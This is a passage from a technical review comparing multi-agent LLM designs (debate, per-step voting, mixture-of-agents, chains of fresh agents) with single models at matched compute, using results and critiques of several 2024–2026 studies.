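The weakest assumption is that agents update by counting answers without judging the reasons for them, so a careful proof counts as much as a guess. Agents that can recognise a sound argument would improve on average. This may be what happened in the arithmetic test by Du and colleagues, where debate beat a vote by nearly 13 points. The argument also assumes that agents are equally likely to be right, which suits copies of one model, although Choi and colleagues extend the result to an average over different agents.

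The theory also led to better debate designs. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In another, an agent adopts the majority answer 30 per cent of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B, both raised the average score after two rounds from 73.3 to about 76.3 per cent, slightly below the 76.9 per cent from a vote with no debate. A version in which agents never abandon a correct answer reached 82.9 per cent after five rounds, but it needs the answer key.

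### Voting at every step

The case for splitting a problem among agents is strongest on long tasks. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2025) studies agents that divide a long input among themselves to track a changing state, recall a fact, or follow a chain of linked facts. Communication provably helps under some conditions, but the gains are limited when there are few agents or they can communicate only a little.

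Long tasks also give errors more chances to accumulate. Suppose that a task has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each one wrong 1 per cent of the time. It completes the task with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. Now a program makes three calls at every step and keeps the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

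and the task succeeds about 97 per cent of the time.

The gain shrinks quickly if the voters share errors, as copies of one model tend to do. If all three calls give the same answer on a random half of the steps and are independent on the rest, the vote is wrong on about $0.005 + 0.5 \times 0.0003 \approx 0.0051$ of the steps, and the task succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. More voters would hardly help, because voting cannot correct errors that all the voters share.

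| Arrangement | Calls | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One call per step | 100 | 37% |
| Vote of three at each step, independent errors | 300 | 97% |
| Vote of three at each step, half of the errors shared | 300 | 60% |
| Three complete runs, at least two of them right | 300 | 30% |

In the last row, the same 300 calls go to three whole attempts and a vote on their final answers. This does worse than a single attempt because each attempt is more likely to fail than succeed. Voting therefore has to happen before errors accumulate. It does not require voters to have roles or read one another's answers.

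*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took splitting to its extreme by dividing the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into single moves. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, single models had failed almost every time once the puzzle had more than five or six disks. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position.

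At every step, the program collected answers until one of them led every other by $k$ votes. If a call is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the correct answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a run that required a lead of two votes would complete the million moves about 35 per cent of the time, and one that required a lead of three would do so 99.9 per cent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues required three, and their run took more than three million calls. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to $s \ln s$.

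Giving each agent several moves would cost more, because whole sequences would have to match to count as votes. With a 1 per cent error rate, agents that handle 500 moves each would cost about 150 times as much as agents that handle one.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so Meyerson and colleagues tried to make them less correlated. The program discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This greatly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. One step still took 18 rounds of voting, but the finished solution had no errors.

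The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out, and the steps were clear beforehand. The position of the disks is also a complete summary of the earlier moves, which a plan for a hydrogen station doesn't have. The handover therefore loses nothing, and Tran and Kiela's inequality becomes an equality. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately avoid human roles and define each agent by its one small step, so their success supports decomposition and voting but not recruited experts or rounds of criticism.

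### The attention tax and the handoff tax

Anchan and Sen's model has room for both conclusions. A task consists of $L$ steps. A single agent keeps its whole record, which starts at $c_0$ tokens and grows by $k$ tokens per step, and its failure rate $\varepsilon(c)$ can rise with the number of tokens $c$ in its context. The model uses the loss

$$g(c) = -\ln(1 - \varepsilon(c)),$$

which is close to the failure rate when that rate is small. Losses add up across steps, and a total loss of $G$ means that the task succeeds with probability $e^{-G}$.

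The alternative to a single agent is a chain of fresh agents, each starting from a summary of $s$ tokens. Each handover adds a handoff tax $h$, the extra loss from information the summary omits. The attention tax is the single agent's extra loss at a given step from having a longer context.

If each agent handles one step, a chain of agents eventually outperforms a single agent if and only if the accuracy the single agent loses to its longer context at each late step exceeds the accuracy lost in a handoff, $h$. If accuracy does not depend on context length, the single agent never does worse than the chain, as Tran and Kiela concluded. When each agent handles several steps, the chain can do better even if the context loss at every step is smaller than $h$, because each handoff avoids the total loss over all of the next agent's steps.

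When the loss rises in a straight line, by $\lambda$ per token, the chain of one-step agents wins once

$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, a summary takes 300, $\lambda$ is 0.000005 and $h$ is 0.02. The single agent's failure rate rises from about 1 per cent to 5 per cent by transaction 22. Its attention tax exceeds the handoff tax from transaction 12, but the earlier handoffs added more risk of failure than they removed, so the chain only becomes more reliable overall at transaction 22.

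Handing over after every step is still wasteful. The best number of steps per agent on a long task is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, which is 4.5 here. In the model, the single agent has a 6 per cent chance of success on a ledger of 50 transactions. A chain of agents has a 22 per cent chance if it hands over after every transaction and a 41 per cent chance if it hands over after every fifth.

The million-step result fits the model as a limiting case. Over a million steps, the error added by each handoff and the error rate of the vote must both be around one in a million or less, and passing on the exact position of the disks makes such low rates possible. A single model that clears its context and continues from its own notes is also a chain, so the benefit comes from managing the context and does not require several agents.

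A separate result compares voting with longer thinking on a single step. If a fraction $\rho$ of the steps behave as one shared draw, voting cannot reduce the error rate below $\rho\varepsilon$ with any number of samples, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of one sample. A single call cannot reduce it below the rate that remains after unlimited thinking. With enough samples and equal budgets, the method with the lower limit is more accurate. For example, if a model errs 16 per cent of the time on a normal budget and 8 per cent however long it thinks, voting is more accurate when $\rho$ is below about one half.

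### A test of the model

Whether irrelevant text makes a model perform worse can depend on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its rate of wrong numbers rose only from 5.5 to 6.0 per cent, but the share of replies missing the required answer line rose from 0 to 25.5 per cent. Repeating the instruction next to the question might fix that with less computation than adding a second agent.

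They then tested the same model on real ledger runs, in which some transactions refer back to earlier ones by number. They measured the attention curve from single-agent runs and the handoff tax from separate paired runs, and used both to predict how often each system would succeed on 100 ledgers of each length. Each agent in the chain handled five transactions. A ledger counted as a success if every step except the percentage fees was right and every note carried the balance over correctly.

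| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

At every ledger length, the model correctly predicted whether the single agent or the chain would do better, and its predictions were within 9 percentage points of each observed rate. On a simpler measure, the final balance, the single agent was right on 49 per cent of the 20-transaction ledgers and the chain on 64 per cent.

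This support is weaker than it looks. The predicted crossover was at 10 transactions, but the shortest ledger had 20, so the test did not include the shorter lengths at which the single agent should win. Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis after the runs had finished. They estimated the handoff tax at 0.036, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true value could be zero.

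The chain and the single agent had the same budget per step, but the chain's notes were extra. With 20 transactions, the chain wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent. With 100, the two wrote about the same number, and the chain read a tenth as many as the single agent. The single agent also had no way to condense its own record, which other researchers have done to keep one agent working through long tasks.

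## Discussion against a single model at matched or larger budgets

Proofs about ideal readers can't settle how real models compare, so researchers have tested groups and single models on the same questions. Some gave both the same budget, and others gave the group up to thirty times as much. The single model matched or beat the group in most tests, but one careful study at equal compute found that the group did better.

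### A worked example in place of a discussion

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a better prompt could replace a discussion. They ran GPT-3.5 on 100 commonsense questions, 100 grade-school word problems and 460 logic puzzles in which the model reads a list of premises and decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown. One version of each prompt included a worked example. For the puzzles, the example labelled every premise and cited the labels at each step of the argument.

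The groups could discuss for up to three rounds. In MAD, two agents argue opposite sides before a judge. In CMD, a design by Wang and colleagues, six agents split into teams. Each agent reads the full arguments of its own team but only the answers of the other teams, and then all six vote. The table gives average percentage accuracy over the three tasks.

| Method | No worked example | Worked example |
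|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Debate, 3 agents | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| Debate, 6 agents | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| CMD, 6 agents | 70.8 | 74.5 |
| MAD, 3 agents | 63.4 | 70.0 |

A three-agent debate beat the single agent by 4.3 points without the example in the prompt, but the single agent had the best average once the example was added. On the word problems, the example raised the single agent from 69 to 83 per cent and the debate only from 78 to 81, so the example and the discussion probably corrected many of the same mistakes. Adding the example to the single agent only makes one prompt longer, whereas three agents over three rounds need nine calls.

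The gaps are small, and on the sets of 100 questions one answer is worth a percentage point. With the example in place, CMD still led by 1.3 points on the logic puzzles, a difference of six puzzles. A prompt that described the question and answer format in detail also helped the single agent, which reached 73.9 per cent on the puzzles, ahead of every group given the same prompt.

### AgentVerse and four other frameworks at six calls each

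*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), originally titled *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested AgentVerse, the debate method of Du and colleagues, and three other frameworks. The researchers used the developers' own code and adjusted the number of rounds so that each framework made about six calls per question. The tests covered four models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 36 settings.

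No framework scored significantly higher than one chain-of-thought call in more than 20 per cent of the settings. AgentVerse did so in roughly 15 per cent, or about five settings. The next table shows the scores with GPT-4o mini. The first column averages the seven benchmarks with short answers, where a vote is possible, and the other two give scores on sets of short Python tasks.

| Method | Seven short-answer benchmarks | HumanEval | MBPP |
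|---|---|---|---|
| One plain call | 74.0 | 66.7 | 58.1 |
| One chain-of-thought call | 79.0 | 78.1 | 62.3 |
| Self-consistency | 80.4 | – | – |
| Debate (Du and colleagues) | 77.7 | 68.1 | 56.9 |
| ChatEval | 78.2 | 71.8 | 53.7 |
| AgentVerse | 76.7 | 85.6 | 58.9 |
| Exchange-of-Thoughts | 75.4 | 73.8 | 56.2 |
| Multi-Persona | 71.3 | 63.0 | 45.8 |

AgentVerse beat the single call by 7.5 points on HumanEval, confirming the gain that Chen and colleagues reported there with GPT-4. The gain does not extend to programming in general, because AgentVerse scored 3.4 points below the same single call on MBPP. It also scored 8.4 points below on competition mathematics.

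The choice of baseline could also explain how the builders found gains where Zhang and colleagues found few. In the table, the frameworks beat a plain call, with no request to reason, in 34 of 45 comparisons using GPT-4o mini. Asking a single call to think step by step added 5 points on the short-answer benchmarks, more than any framework did. Kaesberg's voting groups likewise beat a plain call by about a point on MMLU with the 70B model, but lost to a chain-of-thought call.

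Zhang and colleagues overstate one result when they write that, with GPT-4o mini, the debate method of Du and colleagues scored below chain of thought on all nine benchmarks. Their own scores put debate ahead on grade-school mathematics (94.9 against 93.6) and competition mathematics (75.4 against 72.9). It also beat the vote on competition mathematics, where the vote scored 74.0. In the original tests, too, debate did best on arithmetic.

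### Mixing different models

Zhang and colleagues then made one change to each framework, letting each agent answer with a model drawn at random from a small set instead of running every agent on the same model. This raised the scores of all five frameworks, and they recommend mixed models as the most promising direction for research on debate.

The study compared mixed-model debates with the average of the two models. The better model alone is a harder test, and a relevant one, because anyone with both models can find out which is better and use it. Across the nine benchmarks, the best mixed debate averaged 76.7 per cent, while GPT-4o mini with one chain-of-thought call averaged 77.0 per cent. Mixing improved the debates, but only enough to roughly match a single call.

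Part of the gain may come from the stronger model helping the weaker one. Wang and colleagues found that agents using Google's older Bard model improved when they held discussions with Gemini Pro. In the HCP-MAD tests, two different models did better than two copies of one, so the benefit over a group of identical models seems real. It is less clear how often a mixed group beats its best member on the same budget.

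### One agent against five group designs

Tran and Kiela give the most detailed comparison at a shared reasoning budget. Their questions require several facts, each leading to the next, and come from FRAMES and the part of MuSiQue that needs four such steps (1,175 questions). The prompts include no documents, so the models must rely on what they remember. Tran and Kiela tested both the single agent and the groups with Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

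The single agent received the whole thinking budget in one call. Each group divided the same budget among its working members, in one of five arrangements:

- **Sequential.** A planner breaks the question into ordered steps, one agent carries out each step after reading the earlier results, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- **Subtasks.** A planner finds parts that agents can solve side by side, and an aggregator combines the results.
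- **Roles.** The Solver, Fact Extractor, Skeptic and Second Solver all work on the full question, and an aggregator combines their outputs.
- **Debate.** Two agents answer, each criticises and corrects the other's answer, and a judge picks one.
- **Ensemble.** Several agents answer separately and a judge picks one.

The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the four models and two benchmarks. "Longer" is the single agent with the extra instruction to consider several interpretations first.

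| Thinking-token cap | Single | Longer | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
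| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the best average in every row from 500 tokens upwards. Its lead over debate was 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens and 0.6 at 10,000. This doesn't necessarily show that groups catch up as budgets grow, because the figures in the first column are caps, and the models may use fewer tokens.

With a cap of 1,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B's debaters used all of it, so the cap was cutting their reasoning short. A cap of 10,000 hardly mattered. At that higher cap, the single Qwen agent used 1,462 tokens on average on MuSiQue, while the debate used 4,465 and the ensemble 6,230. The debate and the ensemble caught up with the single agent by using three to four times as many tokens.

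The single agent's advantage is clearer when systems are compared by the tokens they actually used. On FRAMES, the single Qwen agent scored 26.3 per cent with about 1,300 thinking tokens, while the Qwen debate scored 22.8 per cent with 1,000 and 23.2 per cent with about 1,900. On MuSiQue, the single DeepSeek agent scored 41.7 per cent with 724 tokens, while the debate scored 36.0 per cent with about 2,500.

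A small budget cannot explain the Sequential group's lower scores, because the group was still 4 points below the single model at the highest cap. This gap is consistent with the data processing argument, which predicts that each handover loses information. The gap nearly disappeared in runs with newer models and no cap, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1 per cent alone and 48.9 per cent in the Sequential group.

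### Where the questions went wrong

Tran and Kiela also read Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on the 1,175 MuSiQue questions, capped at 1,000 tokens. The single agent and the Sequential group both failed on 714 questions, and the right answer appeared in either one's reasoning in only about 3 per cent of those cases. Most of these failures therefore look like missing knowledge, which copies of the same model cannot supply to each other.

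The single agent was right and the group wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse happened on 72. The group considered about twice as many people, places and things per question, which sometimes turned up an answer the single agent never considered. More often the group drifted from the question. In 23 of its 124 losses, its reasoning contained the right answer but its final reply left it out.

Rewording the questions did not change the ranking. The single agent led the Sequential group in all twelve comparisons across the original wording, a light paraphrase and a complete rewrite.

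### Gemini's token counts and an exception

Two of the four models in the averages are Gemini models, for which Tran and Kiela could match only the requested budgets. Google describes the thinking budget as a guide, not a hard limit. On MuSiQue, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent produced about as much visible reasoning with a cap of 10,000 tokens as with a cap of 1,000. Groups also wrote more than single agents under the same cap. With Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,000 tokens, the Sequential group produced about 693 visible tokens and the single agent 390.

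This may account for much of the groups' lead in the first row of the table. With a cap of 100 on MuSiQue, the reported thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 84 for the single agent, 310 for the debate and 320 for the Sequential group. The model has a minimum budget, which a group probably receives on each of its several calls. On FRAMES at this cap, the debate scored 64.9 per cent and the single agent 36.8, by far the largest gap in favour of a debate.

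Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the exception at larger budgets. On MuSiQue, its debate beat the plain single agent at every token cap, for instance by 47.0 to 41.9 per cent at 5,000 tokens. At that cap, the debate used about 4,600 thinking tokens and the single agent about 1,500. When told to think longer, the single agent used about 2,300 and scored 45.5 per cent, closing most of the gap with half the debate's tokens.

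Tran and Kiela write that the single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every token cap above 100. Their printed intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro contradict this at least twice. On FRAMES at 500 tokens, the intervals for the debate and the Sequential group lie wholly above those of the two single-agent versions. The debate's interval on MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens does too. The intervals need some caution, though, because the debate's MuSiQue score was 45.8, which is below its own interval of 46.1 to 47.7.

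### Corrupted reasoning

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction about degraded context on Qwen3-30B with a cap of 1,000 tokens. The model wrote its reasoning, a program damaged the text, and the model answered from the damaged version. The program replaced words with a mask symbol in one test and with random words in another.

| Share of words altered | Masked, single | Masked, Sequential | Replaced, single | Replaced, Sequential |
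|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% | 23.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% | 22.3 | 22.3 | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% | 22.0 | 23.1 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

The group overtakes the single agent only because the single agent's score falls while the group's hardly changes. One likely reason the group's score holds steady is that the Sequential agents also pass written results from step to step, and the program damaged only their private reasoning.

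The single agent stayed ahead when the program deleted 70 per cent of the words (22.9 against 21.5) and when it inserted up to 30 irrelevant sentences (25.6 against 23.3). Real agents seldom lose most of their own reasoning to random words, but they do have to handle long documents and old records. The experiment did not include these, so it gives little guidance on when a long context makes a group of agents worthwhile.

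### Budgets nearer a million tokens

The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora objected in May 2026 that 10,000 tokens fit in one call and that groups of agents start to matter nearer a million. The token counts support his first point. On these questions the single agents stopped after roughly 700 to 1,700 thinking tokens regardless of their budget, so the experiment could not show what happens when a task is too large for one call.

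The second half is harder to assess, because nobody has run a matched comparison of this kind at that scale on questions answered from memory. The point at which splitting the work starts to help also varies with the model. In Anchan and Sen's ledger runs, a chain of fresh agents beat a single small model even on 20 transactions. Those agents had no roles and no discussion, so the result is better evidence for shorter records than for groups.

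Anthropic's multi-agent system for web research showed a larger gain, outperforming a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. Epoch AI attributes many such improvements to the extra tokens that groups use, so this comparison did not match budgets either. For tasks with tools, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) held the compute budget constant across 260 configurations in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

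### The study in which groups won

Wunderlich and colleagues compared 34 configurations of self-consistency, self-revision, debate and mixture-of-agents, using up to about twenty times the compute of one chain-of-thought call. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model first answer separately. In each later layer, every copy reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes a merged one. After the last layer, one copy writes the final answer. The prompts include answers from only the previous layer, so they do not keep growing as they do in a long debate.

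The table shows the best configuration of each method for Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam.

| Method | Configuration | Calls | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One answer | 1 | 64.3 |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 10 | 68.7 |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4 |

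Debate beat the vote by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7. The largest mixture used 16 calls, but this doesn't give it an unfair advantage over the vote, because votes gained nothing from more than about 10 samples. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, and debate's lead is only 13 questions. The case for mixture-of-agents is stronger, since it also did best on a second benchmark and at several sizes.

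A much smaller mixture, with three copies and two layers, scored 70.1 per cent, beating the vote of ten with only four calls. If the question and each answer are 500 tokens long, as in the earlier price table, the small mixture processes 5,500 tokens and the vote 10,000. This is the best evidence so far that reading other answers can help more than collecting additional ones.

Combining answers from earlier layers works only if those answers are good. Wunderlich and colleagues switched the earlier layers to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and kept the 70B model for the final answer. This setup scored 52.9 per cent, 11 points below the 70B model's score when answering alone. No configuration built from the small model exceeded 53 per cent, though the largest used more compute than a single call to the 70B model.

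The extra compute helped mostly on difficult questions. Averaged over the methods, the largest budgets raised accuracy from 8.4 to 17.4 per cent on questions the model usually failed alone, but only from 94.4 to 96.6 per cent on those it nearly always solved. These results support sending only the hard questions to a group.

### Why the results disagree

These studies compared their groups with different baselines. Wunderlich and colleagues used a model that does not reason at length before answering, which they name as a limitation, while Tran and Kiela used models that do. A model that reasons at length can draft, question and revise an answer within one call, which is roughly what a second layer of copies does for Llama. A vote among Llama's answers is a weaker baseline because it counts the answers and ignores the arguments behind them.

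The questions also differed. MMLU-Pro lists up to ten options, and Llama got many of the questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. A copy that reads several drafts therefore has a fair chance of finding a sound argument and recognising it. On MuSiQue, the right answer was usually missing from every copy's reasoning, so the copies could not find it by reading each other's drafts.

Finally, each team measured compute in its own unit. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time, which favors discussions because they consist largely of reading, and a model can read a whole prompt in one pass but has to write its answer token by token. If the question and each answer are 500 tokens long, the debate with four agents and two rounds processes 16,000 tokens, the vote of ten processes 10,000, and the largest mixture processes 43,500. By total tokens, only the small mixture clearly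 beats the vote.

Tran and Kiela capped thinking tokens but not the tokens agents read, which favours groups, yet groups still did not win on average. Zhang and colleagues counted calls, which also favours groups, and the vote beat debate on most of their benchmarks. These two studies are therefore stronger evidence against debate than the 1.3 points found by Wunderlich and colleagues are for it. Neither study tested mixture-of-agents, so they do not contradict its result for models that do not reason at length.

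### All the roles in one conversation

When every agent runs on the same model, a single agent can play all the roles in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) uses this as the baseline. The program keeps one conversation and goes through the workflow's roles in order, adding each role's instructions and letting the model reply. Tool results go into the same conversation.

The paper proves that this produces the same distribution of transcripts as separate agents. If the model receives the same role prompt and the same history at each step, it gives the same distribution of replies, whether or not the program calls it a new agent. The proof assumes that tools always return the same result for the same input, and that both setups use the same rules for choosing the next speaker and the same method of sampling tokens.

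It also requires that each agent see the whole history. AgentVerse's reviewers don't, because each reads the current solution without the others' comments. In a single conversation, the second reviewer would read the first one's criticism and might repeat it.

A single conversation takes less computation because the provider can store its processing of earlier text, known as the KV cache, and process only new text. If three roles speak in turn about a 500-token question and each writes 500 tokens, separate agents process 500, 1,000 and 1,500 input tokens, or 3,000 in all, while a single conversation processes 1,500. To reuse the cache, the experiments put each role prompt at the end of the conversation, but the proof treats it as the system message, which normally comes first. The model therefore reads slightly different text from what the proof assumes, so the support for the claim of equal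 quality comes from the experiments.

Those experiments ran GPT-4o mini on programming, mathematics, question answering, shopping queries and travel planning. The single agent matched the multi-agent workflows at lower cost. It also matched a workflow that an automatic search had built from GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, though only in a pilot test. The result suggests that splitting the roles among separate agents adds little when they share a model, which makes one conversation with the same steps a fair baseline for a role-based framework. It does not show whether the steps themselves are useful.

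*Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity* (2026) compared single agents and groups under identical prompt instructions on tasks that call for many different ideas, and found that the single agents' ideas varied more. Agents that work in parallel often come up with the same idea, whereas one agent can see what it has already written and avoid repeating it. Asking for several ideas in one reply gave the most variety, without making the ideas less logical.

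### Groups that spent more and lost

In *DeliberationBench*, Kaushal and Singh (2026) compared ways of choosing among answers to 270 questions. Five small models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, each drafted an answer. In the baseline, GPT-4o saw all five drafts and picked the best. In other methods, GPT-4o mini ranked the drafts or scored them on several criteria. In another, five agents each defended one draft through opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments before GPT-4o chose. GPT-4o also judged which method had produced the best final answer.

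The baseline won 82.5 per cent of the comparisons, debate 13.8, ranking 3.2 and scoring 0.6. Debate used about 15,900 tokens per question and the baseline 6,400. Debate did no better on hard questions (14.9 per cent won) than on easy ones (19.2 per cent).

The choice of judge accounts for a good deal of the gap. GPT-4o picked the baseline's answer and then judged whether that answer was the best, so the comparison partly measured its agreement with itself. The debate speeches led it to choose drafts that it ranked lower when it compared the answers directly. Those drafts were not necessarily wrong. Kaushal and Singh report wins rather than accuracy, although every question has a reference answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged instead, it agreed with 78.1 per cent of the baseline's wins, which would still leave the baseline ahead on about 64 per cent of questions. The baseline probably does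 win more often, but by a smaller margin than reported.

The baseline also draws on five models and a stronger judge, so it is not a single model working alone. This makes it a better comparison for a debate, because both start from the same kind of drafts and differ only in the discussion.

In the other test, reported in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) took 44 economics meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and asked each paper's authors to rank three AI reports on it by how useful they were for improving it. A frontier model wrote one report in a single pass, and two multi-agent debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, wrote the others. Havranek and Irsova had built both tools and expected them to win. They registered their plan in advance, hid which system had written which report, and held all three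 reports to the same length and template.

The authors preferred the single pass. On average they ranked it 0.66 places above mad-research (95 per cent interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked all three without ties, the average ranks were about 1.6 for the single pass, 2.3 for mad-research and 2.2 for paper-workshop. Paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass.

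The common length and template may have disadvantaged the debate tools, because a group's extra work could show up as a longer list of problems. The study also covers only finished papers in one field, and it measures how useful the feedback seemed without checking whether the papers improved. Otherwise, its design is an unusually demanding test of the result its authors hoped for, and the judges knew the papers better than any outside reader.

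Havranek and Irsova also had Gemini rank the reports, and its ranking reversed the result by putting paper-workshop first. They chose Gemini because no model of that family had written any of the reports. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the real journal referee's report last, whereas the authors who remembered that report usually ranked it first. With GPT-3.5, AgentVerse's group had its largest lead over a single agent on dialogue, and those scores also come from an AI judge.

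## Controlled comparisons on tasks that need tools and many steps

Most matched tests of agent groups against a single model have used short-answer questions and no tools. Tasks that need tools could suit groups better, because several agents can search different places at once. Kim and colleagues, from Google and MIT, ran the largest controlled test of this. They gave the same tasks, prompts and tools to one agent and to four kinds of group, across six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 configurations.

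### One agent and four kinds of group

The groups differ in who reads whose results:

- **Independent.** Three agents work separately, and the program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator divides the task among three workers, checks what they report and hands out more work, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised.** Three equal agents read one another's findings over three rounds of debate and settle on an answer.
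- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the workers, who can also send messages to each other.

The decentralised group is closest to AgentVerse's horizontal structure. The centralised group partly resembles the vertical structure, because in both one agent reads everyone else's output. However, the centralised group's orchestrator delegates the work that AgentVerse's solver does itself. AgentVerse's tool tasks start like a decentralised group and continue like an independent one, with an evaluator at the end.

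### Results by task

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models. The independent group's scores on the first, third and fourth benchmarks are approximate because they come from rounded percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 50 | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 60.4 |
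| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 100 | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 34.6 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 100 | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 100 | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 | 34.7 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 20 | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 51.1 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 20 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 | 32.8 | 29.4 |

Kim and colleagues report relative changes, which look larger than the differences in scores. Their biggest gain, 80.8 per cent on financial analysis, is a rise from 34.9 to 63.1. The best group on web research gained 9.2 per cent, or about three questions in 100. On software repair, groups lost between 2 and 15 per cent. The smallest loss was for the hybrid groups, which made 92 successful repairs across nine models with 20 tasks each, compared with 94 for the single agents.

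Multi-agent groups clearly did worse on planning, with losses of 39 to 70 per cent. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The centralised group split this into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, which takes a single instant lookup. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent, which crafted the wall, had a necessary job, and messages among the agents used up tokens.

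Financial questions have parts that do not depend on each other. One agent can read news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third assesses the effect on its operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. This contrast is a plausible explanation for the results, but Kim and colleagues have no independent measure of how easily a task divides. Their complexity score is almost the same for the finance (0.407) and planning (0.419) benchmarks, and it depends partly on how much groups lost on each benchmark, so it cannot predict those losses.

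### Whether the budgets matched

Kim and colleagues say in one place that they matched the maximum number of iterations and in another that they matched the number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per task. Other figures in their paper contradict both claims. The caps below come from their description of the set-up, and the last column is calculated from their reported success rates and successes per 1,000 tokens.

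| Design | Cap on iterations | Average turns | Extra turns | Tokens relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 10 | 7.2 | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | Not stated | 11.4 | 58% | 1.3 |
| Decentralised | 27 | 26.1 | 263% | 2.9 |
| Centralised | 45, plus the orchestrator's | 27.7 | 285% | 3.1 |
| Hybrid | Not stated | 44.3 | 515% | 4.8 |

The overhead of 58 to 515 per cent that Kim and colleagues report counts extra turns. The single agent had about five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the hybrid group, although their success rates were almost the same, so their token budgets cannot have matched.

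This imbalance favours the groups, so it strengthens the evidence of their losses on planning and weakens the evidence of their gain on finance. A human expert needs 15 to 30 minutes for a typical finance question, so a cap of ten iterations may have stopped the single agent before it had read enough. Kim and colleagues do not report results for a single agent with 45 iterations, or for several separate attempts with a judge.

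### Where the 45 per cent threshold comes from

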